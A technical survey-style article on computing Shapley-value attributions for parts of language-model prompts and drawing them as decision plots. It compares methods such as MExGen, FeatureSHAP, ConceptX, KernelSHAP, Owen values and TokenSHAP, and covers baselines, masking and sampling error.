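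Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing the Shapley values of the features in each group, since the sum isn't in general a Shapley value of the grouped game and takes longer to compute. Going from 50 features to five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion. However, the sum has one practical advantage for a decision plot, because someone can collapse two rows into one without changing any other row. There is no gold standard for choosing the groups, and Jullum and colleagues suggest that explaining the same prediction under several groupings may help.

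Adding scores is riskier when they are not Shapley values. Dong and colleagues sum token scores to get component scores. One of their methods masks a single token at a time and scores it as one minus the similarity between the old and new responses. No token can get a negative score this way, so a long component tends to get a high total just because it has more tokens. If two tokens carry the same information, masking either one may barely change the response, and their total will be small even if the response depends on having one of them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token attributions within each sentence, which removes the advantage of length. But the averages don't add up to the output, so a decision plot would need the sums.

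### From sentences to phrases in a long document

A news article has too many words to give each one a row, but a row for a whole paragraph may be too coarse to be useful. MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed for summarization and questions about a supplied text, splits text into smaller units only where the extra detail seems worth the computation.

1. A parser splits the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. The user can exempt parts such as punctuation and system prompts.
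2. The method removes units at a coarse level, for example sentences, and computes an attribution for each.
3. It rescales the attributions so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is +1. It then selects units that pass a threshold and are among the k highest.
4. It splits only the selected units into smaller ones and computes attributions again for the mixture.

In the paper's illustration, the question is where Beyoncé was born. The sentence describing her as a singer, songwriter and actress stays whole. The next sentence splits into "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and a clause about her rise to fame.

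The evaluation covered two sets of news articles to summarize and one set of questions about short passages, with 500 to 1,000 examples for each model. The researchers removed the highest-ranked units first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in score, where a larger area is better. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long text, which was given at least as many model calls. MExGen's local variant of SHAP had an area of 13.8 for DistilBART on one of the news sets, compared with 9.4 for PartitionSHAP, and 57.0 for Llama-3-8B on the questions, compared with 38.5. PartitionSHAP had the larger area in one of the eight comparisons, 33.2 to 32.0.

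The units probably contribute to this gain, because even leave-one-out, which just removes each unit once, beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight comparisons when leave-one-out used MExGen's units. How much they contribute is unclear, since PartitionSHAP also uses a different algorithm. MExGen also outperformed rankings the models generated when prompted to identify which parts had mattered. The gap was wide for the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 on one news set (19.0 against 9.5) and narrow for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on the other (14.0 against 13.5).

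MExGen gives detail where the text matters most without a row for every word, but its selection rule can leave influential phrases hidden inside unsplit sentences. A sentence that strongly lowers the score has an attribution near −1 after rescaling, so the method is unlikely to split it, and the reader won't see which phrase lowered the score. A sentence in which two phrases cancel out has an attribution near zero and may never be split either. The final rows also differ between articles, so the result suits a plot with a single line. That line still needs an additivity check, because neither leave-one-out nor the local variant of SHAP guarantees that the attributions sum to the output.

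### Parts of a programming task

Programming prompts seldom have labelled slots, but a programmer can still recognize parts such as a task summary, a constraint or a function signature. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a method built around such parts.

FeatureSHAP first splits the prompt into parts. GPT-4.1-mini splits written task descriptions. It has to copy the text exactly, and the software checks that the pieces reproduce the original when joined. For source code, a parser separates the function's declaration from each of its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP then removes different combinations of parts, runs the model on what remains and measures how similar each output is to the original output. CodeBLEU compares generated code by wording, syntax and data flow, and BERTScore compares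 generated text. Each part's attribution is its Shapley value for this similarity. A 200-token prompt might have only eight parts, which gives 256 combinations instead of the 2^200 that individual tokens would give.

The first test inserted an irrelevant sentence into the prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code, the inserted sentence received 1.1% of the credit on average, compared with 16.8% when the scores were random. This test is easier to pass than it looks, because in every case kept, removing the sentence from the full prompt changes nothing, so the sentence can receive credit only through its effects on incomplete prompts.

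A harder test inserted a part of another prompt from the same benchmark and compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output and assigned scores directly. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted part less credit on average than GPT-5-mini did in five of eight combinations of task and model, and most of the differences were under one percentage point.

The researchers also asked 37 people to judge six explanations, three for generated code and three for summaries of code. They call the participants practitioners, but 18 were PhD students, eight were master's students and only seven worked in industry. All came from the researchers' academic network. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for usefulness and for whether the highlighted parts were the important ones, although one code example had a median of 3 on the second question. Like the survey ratings of BERTScore explanations,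 these ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the rest.

FeatureSHAP produces rows that a programmer can act on. For example, if a requirement gets almost no credit, the programmer can check whether the code meets it. The rows don't show which words within a part had the effect. Vitale and colleagues also warn that a model may rely on cues that cross the boundaries between parts. FeatureSHAP scales its scores to sum to one, so a decision plot would need the unscaled values and the similarity at the starting point.

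Several prompts can't automatically share FeatureSHAP's rows, because the splitter numbers the parts, and the third part may be a constraint in one task and an example in another. Vitale and colleagues propose collecting prompts with a common structure and comparing attributions by section, such as instructions, requirements and constraints. Those sections would also work as shared rows in a decision plot. If one prompt had two constraints and another had only one, the two constraints would have to be combined into one row, either by adding their attributions or by merging the parts.

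### Content words only

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) uses one word per row but leaves out words with little meaning of their own. Its method, ConceptX, uses a parser to find content words such as nouns and verbs, then looks them up in ConceptNet, a knowledge graph with over 8 million nodes. It treats words with more links as richer in meaning, though it typically keeps all the words it finds. ConceptX then removes or replaces different combinations of these words, leaving function words such as "the" and "of" in every version of the prompt.

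The value function is the similarity between the text embeddings of the new response and a target. The target can be the original response, a reference text or an aspect such as "woman". A concept's attribution is the average similarity for sampled versions of the prompt that contain it minus the average for those that don't. These differences don't necessarily add up to the output, so a decision plot would need proper Shapley values for the same concepts.

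ConceptX did best at finding a known source of bias. The researchers wrote 240 neutral instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and were likely to draw stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases on all three models tested, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%. Some of that advantage comes from ConceptX excluding function words from its ranking, so they can't take the top places. Every prompt has a gender word in the same role, so these prompts could share a row for it, as they would for a template field.

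One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Deleting the concept ConceptX ranked highest cut the jailbreaks' success rate against Mistral-7B from 46% to 24%. Deleting TokenSHAP's top token cut it to 31%, and deleting a random token cut it to 38%. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the harmful word and deleting that word worked slightly better than ConceptX, cutting the rate to 23%.

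Results for sentiment were mixed. Amara and colleagues deleted the top-ranked word from movie-review sentences and measured the change in the probability of the original sentiment. With Mistral-7B, the best version of ConceptX produced a change of 0.253 and TokenSHAP 0.236. With Gemma-3-4B, TokenSHAP produced the larger change, 0.333 against 0.297. They suggest that Gemma depends more on words such as "not" and "without". That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because a separate classifier measured the change in sentiment.

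The ConceptX paper acknowledges that the method may overlook negation, and the "not bad" example shows how this would look in a decision plot. If "not" stays in every version of the phrase and "bad" is the only concept, the line starts at −1, the score for "not" alone, and "bad" gets +2. With a row for each word, the line started at 0, "not" got +1 and "bad" got 0. Both lines end at +1 and pass the additivity check, but the one-row plot makes "bad" look like praise.

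## Removing a part of the prompt and setting the baseline

When SHAP treats age as missing from a census record, the software can fill in other people's ages and average the model's outputs. A sentence in a prompt has no ready set of replacement values, so the analyst has to decide what the model receives instead. That decision affects both the contributions and the starting point of the line in the decision plot.

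### Six ways to take out two words

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The company reported very strong earnings" and a question about whether this news is good or bad. The table shows the model's input when "very strong" is removed. The symbol □ stands for a mask token, a special token that marks a gap.

| Method | What the model reads | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The company reported earnings. | What if this were absent? |
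| Mask token | The company reported □ □ earnings. | What if this were absent? |
| Collapsed mask | The company reported ... earnings. | What if this were absent? |
| Blocked attention | The original sentence, but other positions get no information from "very strong" | What if this were absent? |
| Neutral replacement | The company reported its usual earnings. | What if this said something else? |
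| Replacement by a second model | The company reported record quarterly earnings, or much lower earnings, and so on | What if this said something else? |

Deletion works with any model. It happens to leave a fluent sentence here, but deleting "earnings" instead would leave "The company reported very strong."

A mask token suits models such as BERT, which learn to fill in masked words during training. But most models that write text learn only to predict the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models never learned to treat padding tokens or zero vectors as missing information.

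The "..." that SHAP's text masker inserts is at least ordinary text, but the model may treat it as a sign of hesitation or of words omitted from a quotation.

Blocking attention to part of the prompt leaves the text unchanged. Attention is the step in each layer that lets one position use information from others, and the software sets the attention weights on the blocked positions to zero. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs don't normally provide.

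### Absent, or saying something else

*llmSHAP* (2025) describes removal as measuring how much the output changes when a feature is absent. This differs from measuring the change when the feature has another value. In the loan prompt, the model may treat an application with no debt figure as incomplete. If we delete "$5,000", the attribution combines the benefit of stating a debt with the benefit of that debt being small. If we replace it with a typical debt, the attribution includes only the benefit of the debt being small. Replacement is better for a bank that wants to know why one applicant did better than another.

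Deleting part of a prompt can also replace information instead of removing it. For example, deleting "not" from "The company did not report a loss" leaves "The company did report a loss", which means the opposite, when we wanted a text that doesn't mention the matter.

*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, an interactive tool that can remove or replace parts of a prompt. The tool uses a parser to work out which words depend on which. In "intense pain in the neck", it can remove "intense" or "in the neck", but it won't remove "neck" and leave "in" behind. In a test on 5,000 sentences from five fields, a grammar checker found no new errors in an average of 97.2% of the shortened versions. The published samples still include some odd ones, such as "You're losing money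 in than one way."

Users can type their own replacement text or choose from a language model's suggestions, some of which keep the meaning while others change it. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 recommends the drug nitrofurantoin for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant. Deleting "at 22 weeks gestation" shows whether the recommendation depends on the phrase. Replacing it with "at 38 weeks gestation", when the drug is unsuitable, tests whether the model uses the information correctly. After this change, the probability of recommending the drug was below 0.5 in most but not all versions of the prompt.

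The Shapley formula requires a score for every coalition, including one that keeps "in the neck" and drops "pain". LLM Analyzer excludes that coalition to keep the text grammatical. It estimates attributions by regression on the permitted versions of the prompt, so they are not exact Shapley values over all coalitions.

### Where the line starts

The base value is v(∅), the score when every explained part is absent. Our choice of removal method also sets the base value. Here are some made-up scores for applicant A's loan prompt. We explain only income and debt, and leave the purpose and the instructions in place.

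| | Fields left empty | Fields masked | Values from other applicants, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field (base value) | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Income only | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Debt only | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Both fields | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Attribution of income | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Attribution of debt | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

All three lines end at +2.0 and pass the additivity check. Income matters more than debt when the fields are empty, less when they are masked, and twice as much as debt when the comparison is with other applicants. None of these results is wrong, but readers can't interpret a plot that doesn't state its baseline.

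The last column is closest to the census plot, whose base value was an average prediction. If x_S is the part of the prompt that stays and r is one of R reference prompts, the value function is

v(S) = (1/R) Σ f(x_S, with the other fields taken from r).

One way to remove a field is to replace its value with those from a set of reference applications and average the resulting scores. When every field is removed, the baseline is the average score of the reference applications, provided the rest of the prompt is the same. This works for template fields because other prompts have values for the same fields. With three fields and 100 reference applications, exact Shapley values require 701 scores, compared with eight when each coalition has only one masked version. SHAP's text masker doesn't do this averaging, since it returns only one masked version for each coalition.

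When several prompts share a plot, masking may make their lines start at different places. For example, if "a car for work" becomes four mask tokens and "a wedding" becomes two, the fully masked prompts differ. Collapsing each field to a single mask avoids this.

A baseline prompt usually works better if it keeps the instructions and empties only the parts being explained. An entirely empty prompt is rarely useful because, without the instruction to answer "Yes" or "No", the model is unlikely to produce either word, and the difference between their log-probabilities has little to do with loans.

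LLM Analyzer's base value is the intercept of the regression rather than a measured score. If every version of a sentence keeps a core such as "A woman presents", the regression can't separate the core's contribution from the intercept. A decision plot could instead start at the measured score for the core alone, with attributions recomputed to add up from that score.

### Text the model would not normally read

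A common objection to deletion and masking is that they produce text unlike anything the model was trained on, so the change in output might reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the missing words. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) raised this objection to methods that replace a token with zeros.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual the altered text is for two versions of Gemma-2b, an off-the-shelf model trained to follow instructions and a model fine-tuned for the classification task. They took 200 movie-review sentences and altered the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest. They counted an input as out of distribution if its negative log-likelihood was above the 99th percentile for the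 original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

| Change to the text | Out of distribution, off-the-shelf model | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewriting by an editor model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The first column of percentages matters more because most decision plots of language models would explain off-the-shelf models. Its percentages are hard to reconcile with *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and claims that a mask token introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. Gemma-2b is a small model from 2024, and larger models may handle broken text better, but the claim needs evidence for the particular model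 being explained.

The percentages don't show how wrong the attributions are, because an improbable sentence can still get a sensible answer. The measure also favours the editor models, which are language models and tend to write probable text. More worryingly, the choice of replacement changed the researchers' rankings of attribution methods by faithfulness. For the off-the-shelf model, the rankings agreed well across the three editor models but poorly across the other replacements. For the fine-tuned model, they agreed across all the replacements.

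In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested how deleting words affects BERT classifiers on three tasks. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Shapley values are closer to the second case. In a random order, a feature is equally likely to be added at any position, so on average half of the other features are missing when it is added. Some of the larger drop comes from lost information rather than broken text, because a review with half its words missing tells the classifier less.

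### What a second model adds

Kim and colleagues' remedy was to let BERT suggest replacements for a missing word and to average over them:

f(without word i) = Σ p(w | rest) × f(rest with w in the gap),

where p(w | rest) is BERT's probability for the word w. This comes close to Lundberg and Lee's original value function, the expected output given the features that remain. The difficulty is that BERT often puts the original word back. If BERT gives the original word a probability p, the attribution on the probability scale becomes

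(1 − p) × (score with the original word − average score with the other words).

In an example from Pham and colleagues, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when the word is removed from "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." Even if replacing "hot" with any other word changed the classifier's output from 1 to 0, "hot" would get an attribution of only 0.0003. The attribution was also near zero with log-odds, which Kim and colleagues use instead of probabilities. It stayed near zero after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights three times, so it could hardly reflect the classifier's behavior. Across the three tasks, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time.

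Someone who draws a decision plot usually wants to know which words the model relied on, and a classifier can rely heavily on a predictable word. The near-zero value for "hot" can be defended if the question is instead how much information each word adds, because "hot" adds little once the reader has seen "air balloons".

The original evidence for the method was also partly circular. Kim and colleagues tested their attributions by letting BERT replace the top-ranked words, which favours attributions computed with BERT. When Pham and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words instead, the method did worse than attributions computed by simple deletion. They also ran tests that retrained the classifier on altered text, and found no evidence that the method was better than deletion.

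Fluent replacement did help when many words were missing at once, as in LIME's samples. Filling those gaps with BERT gave slightly but consistently better results in the retraining tests, though the attributions agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important. Shapley coalitions also leave many gaps, so fluent replacement is worth considering for them too. Pham and colleagues suggest that it may work better for phrases than for single words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) recommends removing closely related parts together, such as a city and its state. If only "Florida" is removed, a model can still predict it from "Palm Coast", whichever removal method is used.

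Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor models have a different bias, because each one is given the classifier's second-ranked label and generates text to fit it. This is useful for testing attributions but gives a poor base value. The line for a favourable review would start at the classifier's output for an unfavourable rewrite, and much of its movement would come from words the editor inserted.

### Baselines and axioms for financial text

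*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) computes a *baseline Shapley value* by replacing each absent phrase with its counterpart in a baseline text. For "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter", the baseline is "The company reported financial statement for this year." FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text, scores the baseline −0.04 and the full sentence 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. "Strong" accounts for 0.95 of the 0.98 increase, "earnings" for 0.05 and "for this quarter" for −0.02.

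In another example, a BART model assigns companies to sectors. The baseline is "The company is a leading marketplace", and the features are the words "AI" and "lending", placed before "marketplace".

| Words added | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| None (base value) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| "AI lending" | 0.56 | 0.33 |
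| Attribution of "AI" | +0.55 | −0.31 |
| Attribution of "lending" | −0.22 | +0.48 |

The attribution of "AI" for technology is the average of its effect alone (0.58) and its effect when added after "lending" (0.51). Every version is a readable sentence, so broken text is hardly a problem. Keeping every version readable is easier with two optional modifiers than with a whole prompt.

Chen and Guo propose axioms based on what a financial analyst would expect, and prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy most of them. The main ones are:

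- If a phrase never lowers the score relative to its baseline, whatever the other text, its attribution is not negative.
- If a stronger phrase scores at least as high as a weaker one in every context, its attribution is at least as high. "Strong" gets 0.95, for example, and "stable" gets 0.57 in the same sentence.
- If one phrase always raises the score at least as much as another phrase, it gets at least as much credit.
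- If a phrase always raises one model's score at least as much as another model's, its attribution is at least as high for the first model.

Two more axioms cover effects that shrink or grow as the wording gets stronger. The proofs are short because a Shapley value is a weighted average of changes in the score. If none of the changes is negative, the average can't be negative either.

These results hold only if the language model behaves as the analyst expects, and they don't establish that it does. This assumption can fail with negation. "Bad" lowered the score by two points on its own but raised it by two points after "not", so the first axiom doesn't apply to it. The proofs also hold for any baseline, so they can't show that a particular one is sensible. Chen and Guo cite the third axiom when they find that "gross margin" gets a higher attribution than "earnings" in a sentence about Tesla,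 but the axiom doesn't work in reverse, so a higher attribution doesn't prove that the phrase has a larger effect in every context. Chen and Guo also show that the axioms can't be extended to compare different phrases across different models.

In their largest experiment, GPT-5.2 rates the risks in companies' annual filings from 0 to 10, with each risk heading as a feature. Silicon Valley Bank's filing for 2022, the year before it collapsed, scores 10.0, of which credit risks account for 4.04 and market and liquidity risks for 2.75. The baseline is supposed to be empty text, but no text is removed. The prompt includes the full filing, lists every combination of headings and requests all the scores at once. It also instructs the model to give the empty combination 0, so the base value is imposed rather than measured. Generic risk statements are also to be scored as 0, which may be why "General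 Risk Factors" gets only 0.22. Averaging 30 runs gives narrow confidence intervals, but these measure how repeatable the ratings are, not the effect of removing text.

For the shoe company Crocs, the baseline is the previous year's filing, and the model compares the two documents in a separate call for each combination. The 2021 filing scores 5.33 points riskier than the 2020 one. Financial and accounting risks contribute +2.80, which Chen and Guo connect to debt from an acquisition. Economic risks contribute −0.70 because the effects of the pandemic had eased. Chen and Guo would expect the economy heading to raise the score against an empty baseline, since it describes real risks, but here it is compared with the previous year's version, which described worse ones.

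## Estimating Shapley values with a limited number of model calls

Computing exact Shapley values soon becomes impractical because each extra part of the prompt doubles the number of coalitions to score. The loan prompt has 32 coalitions when split into its five sentences and 524,288 when split into its 19 words. A decision plot with 20 rows, the default maximum, would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 scores for each line, which would take about 12 days at one second per call.

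Estimators use only a small share of the model scores needed to calculate Shapley values exactly. All of them can make individual steps in the decision plot somewhat inaccurate, which is tolerable if the reader knows the size of the error. Some also lose additivity, so the plotted line doesn't end at the model's actual output.

### Sampling orders of arrival

Applicant A's loan prompt is small enough to check an estimate against the exact answer. Its three fields can arrive in six orders.

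| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds | Purpose adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, purpose | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Income, purpose, debt | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Debt, income, purpose | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Debt, purpose, income | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Purpose, income, debt | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Purpose, debt, income | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each order, the software starts from the baseline prompt, adds one part at a time and records each change in the score. Twenty parts can be ordered in more than 10¹⁸ ways, but sampling 50 orders takes only 952 calls. Two of these are for the baseline and the full prompt, which all the orders share, and each order needs 19 more for the steps in between.

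This method preserves additivity no matter how few orders it uses. Every row of the table sums to 3.0, the full rise from −1.0 to +2.0, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, and so does any average of the rows. But the steps can be badly wrong even when the line ends in the right place. A plot based only on the top row would show purpose as the most important field, when it is the least important.

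A simple way to improve the estimate is to run each sampled order in reverse as well. In any one order, an interaction between two parts is credited entirely to the part that arrives later. Averaging an order with its reverse splits the interaction equally, as the Shapley value does. If the model has no interactions among three or more parts, one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values. This is probably the reasoning behind a comment in Apache's open-source code for SHAP values that one permutation should in theory be enough for models with up to second-order interactions. A single order without its reverse isn't enough even for the phrase "not bad", because it credits the interaction entirely to whichever word arrives later. The code uses 10 permutations by default.

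For applicant A, averaging the top row with its reverse gives 1.6 for income, 0.6 for debt and 0.8 for purpose. The remaining error comes from the 1.2 points that appear only when all three fields are present. The average splits these points equally between income and purpose and gives none to debt, because debt is in the middle of both orderings.

Captum's sampling function can add several tokens at once as a group, and it gives every token in the group the attribution of the whole group. If a four-token phrase raises the score by 0.5, each of its tokens gets +0.5, and summing them would count the phrase four times. A decision plot should use only one of the four values for the phrase's row.

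### KernelSHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggested Shapley values for explaining predictions several years before Lundberg and Lee's paper. The textbook chapter *SHAP* describes the later work as "basically a new way to estimate Shapley values". The general-purpose estimator from that work is KernelSHAP, which finds the attributions by regression. It scores a set of coalitions and fits the additive formula φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ to the scores, weighting a coalition of s parts out of n by

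w(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 20 parts, a coalition of one part has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten parts has a weight of about 0.000001. Coalitions with almost everything present or almost everything missing therefore count for much more individually.

The weighting formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are treated as infinite. The regression must therefore match the baseline score and the full score exactly, which makes KernelSHAP's attributions sum to the difference between the two. With these weights, a regression gives exact Shapley values if it uses all the coalitions and an estimate if it uses only a sample of them.

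Suppose we score only the baseline, the full prompt and the three versions of applicant A's prompt with one field missing. Removing income, debt or purpose lowers the score by 2.4, 2.0 or 1.4. These drops sum to 5.8, which is 2.8 more than the 3.0 difference between the full prompt and the baseline, so the regression subtracts 0.93 from each. This gives 1.47 for income, 1.07 for debt and 0.47 for purpose. These estimates are close to the exact values and take five model calls instead of eight. The regression makes the estimates sum to 3.0 even when they are far off, so passing an additivity check is no evidence that KernelSHAP had enough samples.

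### Owen values

Text has a natural hierarchy of paragraphs, sentences and words. SHAP's partition explainer (the PartitionSHAP method compared with MExGen) uses such a hierarchy to reduce the number of model calls. It divides the credit between two large pieces of text, then divides each piece's share between two smaller pieces, and so on down to the tokens.

The results are *Owen values*, which average only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. If income and debt form a group called finances, purpose can't arrive between them, which leaves four of the six orders in the table. The Owen values are 1.3 for income, 0.9 for debt and 0.8 for purpose. The total for finances is 2.2, the same as when the two fields were merged into one player. According to SHAP's documentation, one of the explainer's main attractions is that a group of closely related features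 gets the credit it would have had as a unit.

The explainer needs fewer model calls because it treats distant text as a block. To divide credit between two words, it scores the text with the rest of the sentence present or absent, the other sentences present or absent, and so on, but it never mixes half of one sentence with half of another. In a balanced tree over 16 words, each word has four levels above it and therefore 16 such contexts, which makes 256 marginal contributions in total. Without the tree, each word has 32,768 contexts. The number of model calls for a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of parts, while for exact computation with KernelSHAP or ordinary sampling it grows exponentially.

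Owen values keep additivity because each split in the tree divides a group's full credit among its parts. They equal the ordinary Shapley values for a linear model, but for other models they depend on the tree. For example, grouping debt with purpose instead of with income would raise income's value from 1.3 to 1.6. Anyone who publishes such a plot should therefore describe the tree as well as the baseline.

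### What sampling error does to a line

The standard error of an attribution estimated from m randomly sampled orders is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the change the part causes across orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. In applicant A's table, income adds between 0.8 and 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.72, so 50 random orders would give a standard error of 0.10. Sampling is unnecessary in this example because there are only six orders, but the same formula applies to 20 parts, where listing every order is impossible.

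The errors in different rows are linked because each order's changes sum to the same total. An overestimate for income therefore comes with an underestimate in at least one other row. A line from permutation sampling is exact at both ends and uncertain in between. With purpose in the lowest row, debt above it and income at the top, the standard error of the line's position is zero at the start, 0.08 after purpose, 0.10 after debt and zero at the end.

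Sampling error matters most when several lines share a plot. A gap between two lines halfway up may be sampling noise even though both end at the correct predictions. Using the same sampled orders for both prompts usually helps, because unusual orders then tend to push both lines the same way. Sampling error can also change which part looks most important. Since the plot sorts rows by importance, the lines may then change shape much more than the attributions did.

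*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) found that importance rankings were less stable for longer inputs in two text-classification datasets, Yelp reviews and the sentence pairs of MNLI. The R package shapr, which implements KernelSHAP, can print the standard deviations of its Shapley value estimates. SHAP's decision plot doesn't show standard deviations, so anyone who publishes a plot has to report them separately.

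### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), the best-known estimator written specifically for prompts, deletes various combinations of words, runs the model on each shortened prompt and measures how similar each response is to the response to the full prompt. A word's score is the average similarity for the combinations that contain it minus the average for those that don't. ConceptX calculates the same difference for concepts.

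Horovicz and Goldshmidt describe the result as an estimate of the Shapley value. But if the averages run over all subsets of the words, the difference equals

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S without word i. This is the *Banzhaf value*, another measure from cooperative game theory. (TokenSHAP leaves out the empty prompt, which makes a small difference.) The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so that the one coalition with no other words counts as much as all the middle-sized coalitions of a given size together.

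When three words matter only together, v is 1 with all three words and 0 otherwise, and each word gets a Shapley value of 1/3. For the Banzhaf value, the other two words form four coalitions, and adding the third word changes the score in only one of them. Each word therefore gets 1/4, and a line built from these values would end at 3/4 instead of 1. For ten words that matter only together, the Banzhaf values sum to about 0.02. The sum can also be too large. If any two of the three words are enough to make v equal 1, each word gets a Banzhaf value of 1/2 and the line ends at 1.5.

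Things are worse if the only samples are prompts with one word missing. If v₍₋ᵢ₎ is the similarity after removing word i, and v̄ is the average of these similarities over all n words, TokenSHAP's raw score becomes

φᵢ = [ n / (n − 1) ] × ( v̄ − v₍₋ᵢ₎ ).

These scores always sum to zero, because they measure each word against the average word. Suppose removing each of three words in turn leaves similarities to the original response of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The raw scores are −0.3, −0.3 and +0.6. The ranking is sensible, but the negative signs are misleading, because removing either of the first two words also made the response less similar to the original. In a decision plot, the line would move away from its base value and then return to it.

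This case is not rare. The algorithm printed in the TokenSHAP paper sets the number of combinations N to the smaller of n and a chosen share of all combinations, then draws N − n random combinations on top of the n with one word missing. N cannot exceed n, so the printed algorithm never draws any random combinations. This is probably a misprint, since the paper also tests how accuracy changes with the sampling share. However, a Hugging Face adaptation of TokenSHAP's code for classifying financial statements also removes only one word at a time unless the user raises the sampling share above its default of zero. The official library may behave differently.

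When the adaptation of TokenSHAP draws random combinations, it picks their size first and then their words, so very small and very large combinations are overrepresented. A combination that contains a given word therefore tends to be large and to contain the other words too, which gives each word some credit for the others' effects. If one word out of 20 determined the whole score, each of the other 19 would get about a quarter of that word's credit, although their Shapley and Banzhaf values are zero. Finally, the adaptation rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which discards their original signs and sum.

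A user who has already run TokenSHAP can still get a proper decision plot line from its model calls. TokenSHAP's similarities are scores of coalitions, so KernelSHAP's regression can be fitted to them after one extra call for the baseline prompt.

The experimental evidence for TokenSHAP is thin. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from the Alpaca dataset and checked whether the method gave those words less importance than the real ones. The mean difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for Llama 3 when prompted to rate the words itself, and 0.017 for random scores, which should show no difference on average. TokenSHAP's advantage over random scores, 0.016, is therefore no bigger than the difference random scores produced on their own. The paper gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. Its abstract also claims better agreement with human judgments,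 but neither of its two experiments used human judgments.

The paper's second experiment compared estimates with what the paper calls true Shapley values. Always including the prompts with one word missing kept accuracy fairly stable at low sampling shares, and accuracy improved once the share reached 0.4. For a prompt of 20 words, a share of 0.4 means about 419,000 calls. Because the number of calls at a fixed share grows exponentially with prompt length, it's more useful to set a budget of calls.

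*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) extends the approach to the tools an AI agent can use, such as a calculator or a stock-price lookup, and adds it to the same library. This paper gives the correct Shapley formula. With eight tools and a sampling share of 0.5, the method needs about 130 runs of the agent instead of 256. But the formula compares each coalition with and without a tool, and a random half of the coalitions contains both members of only about a quarter of those pairs. The paper doesn't explain how it handles incomplete pairs, so the scores aren't guaranteed to add up.

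Over three runs on nine prompts, the scores had a mean cosine similarity of 0.945. Each prompt had only three tools, and therefore eight coalitions, so this was an easy test of sampling. Even so, the calculator's score for a single arithmetic question ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. Horovicz also reports that removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity to the original response by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. The method partly guarantees this difference, because it computes its scores from the same single-tool removals.

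### Random responses

So far each coalition has had one fixed score. If the score depends on a response that the model samples, the same coalition can get different scores on different calls. *llmSHAP* works out which Shapley properties still hold in that case.

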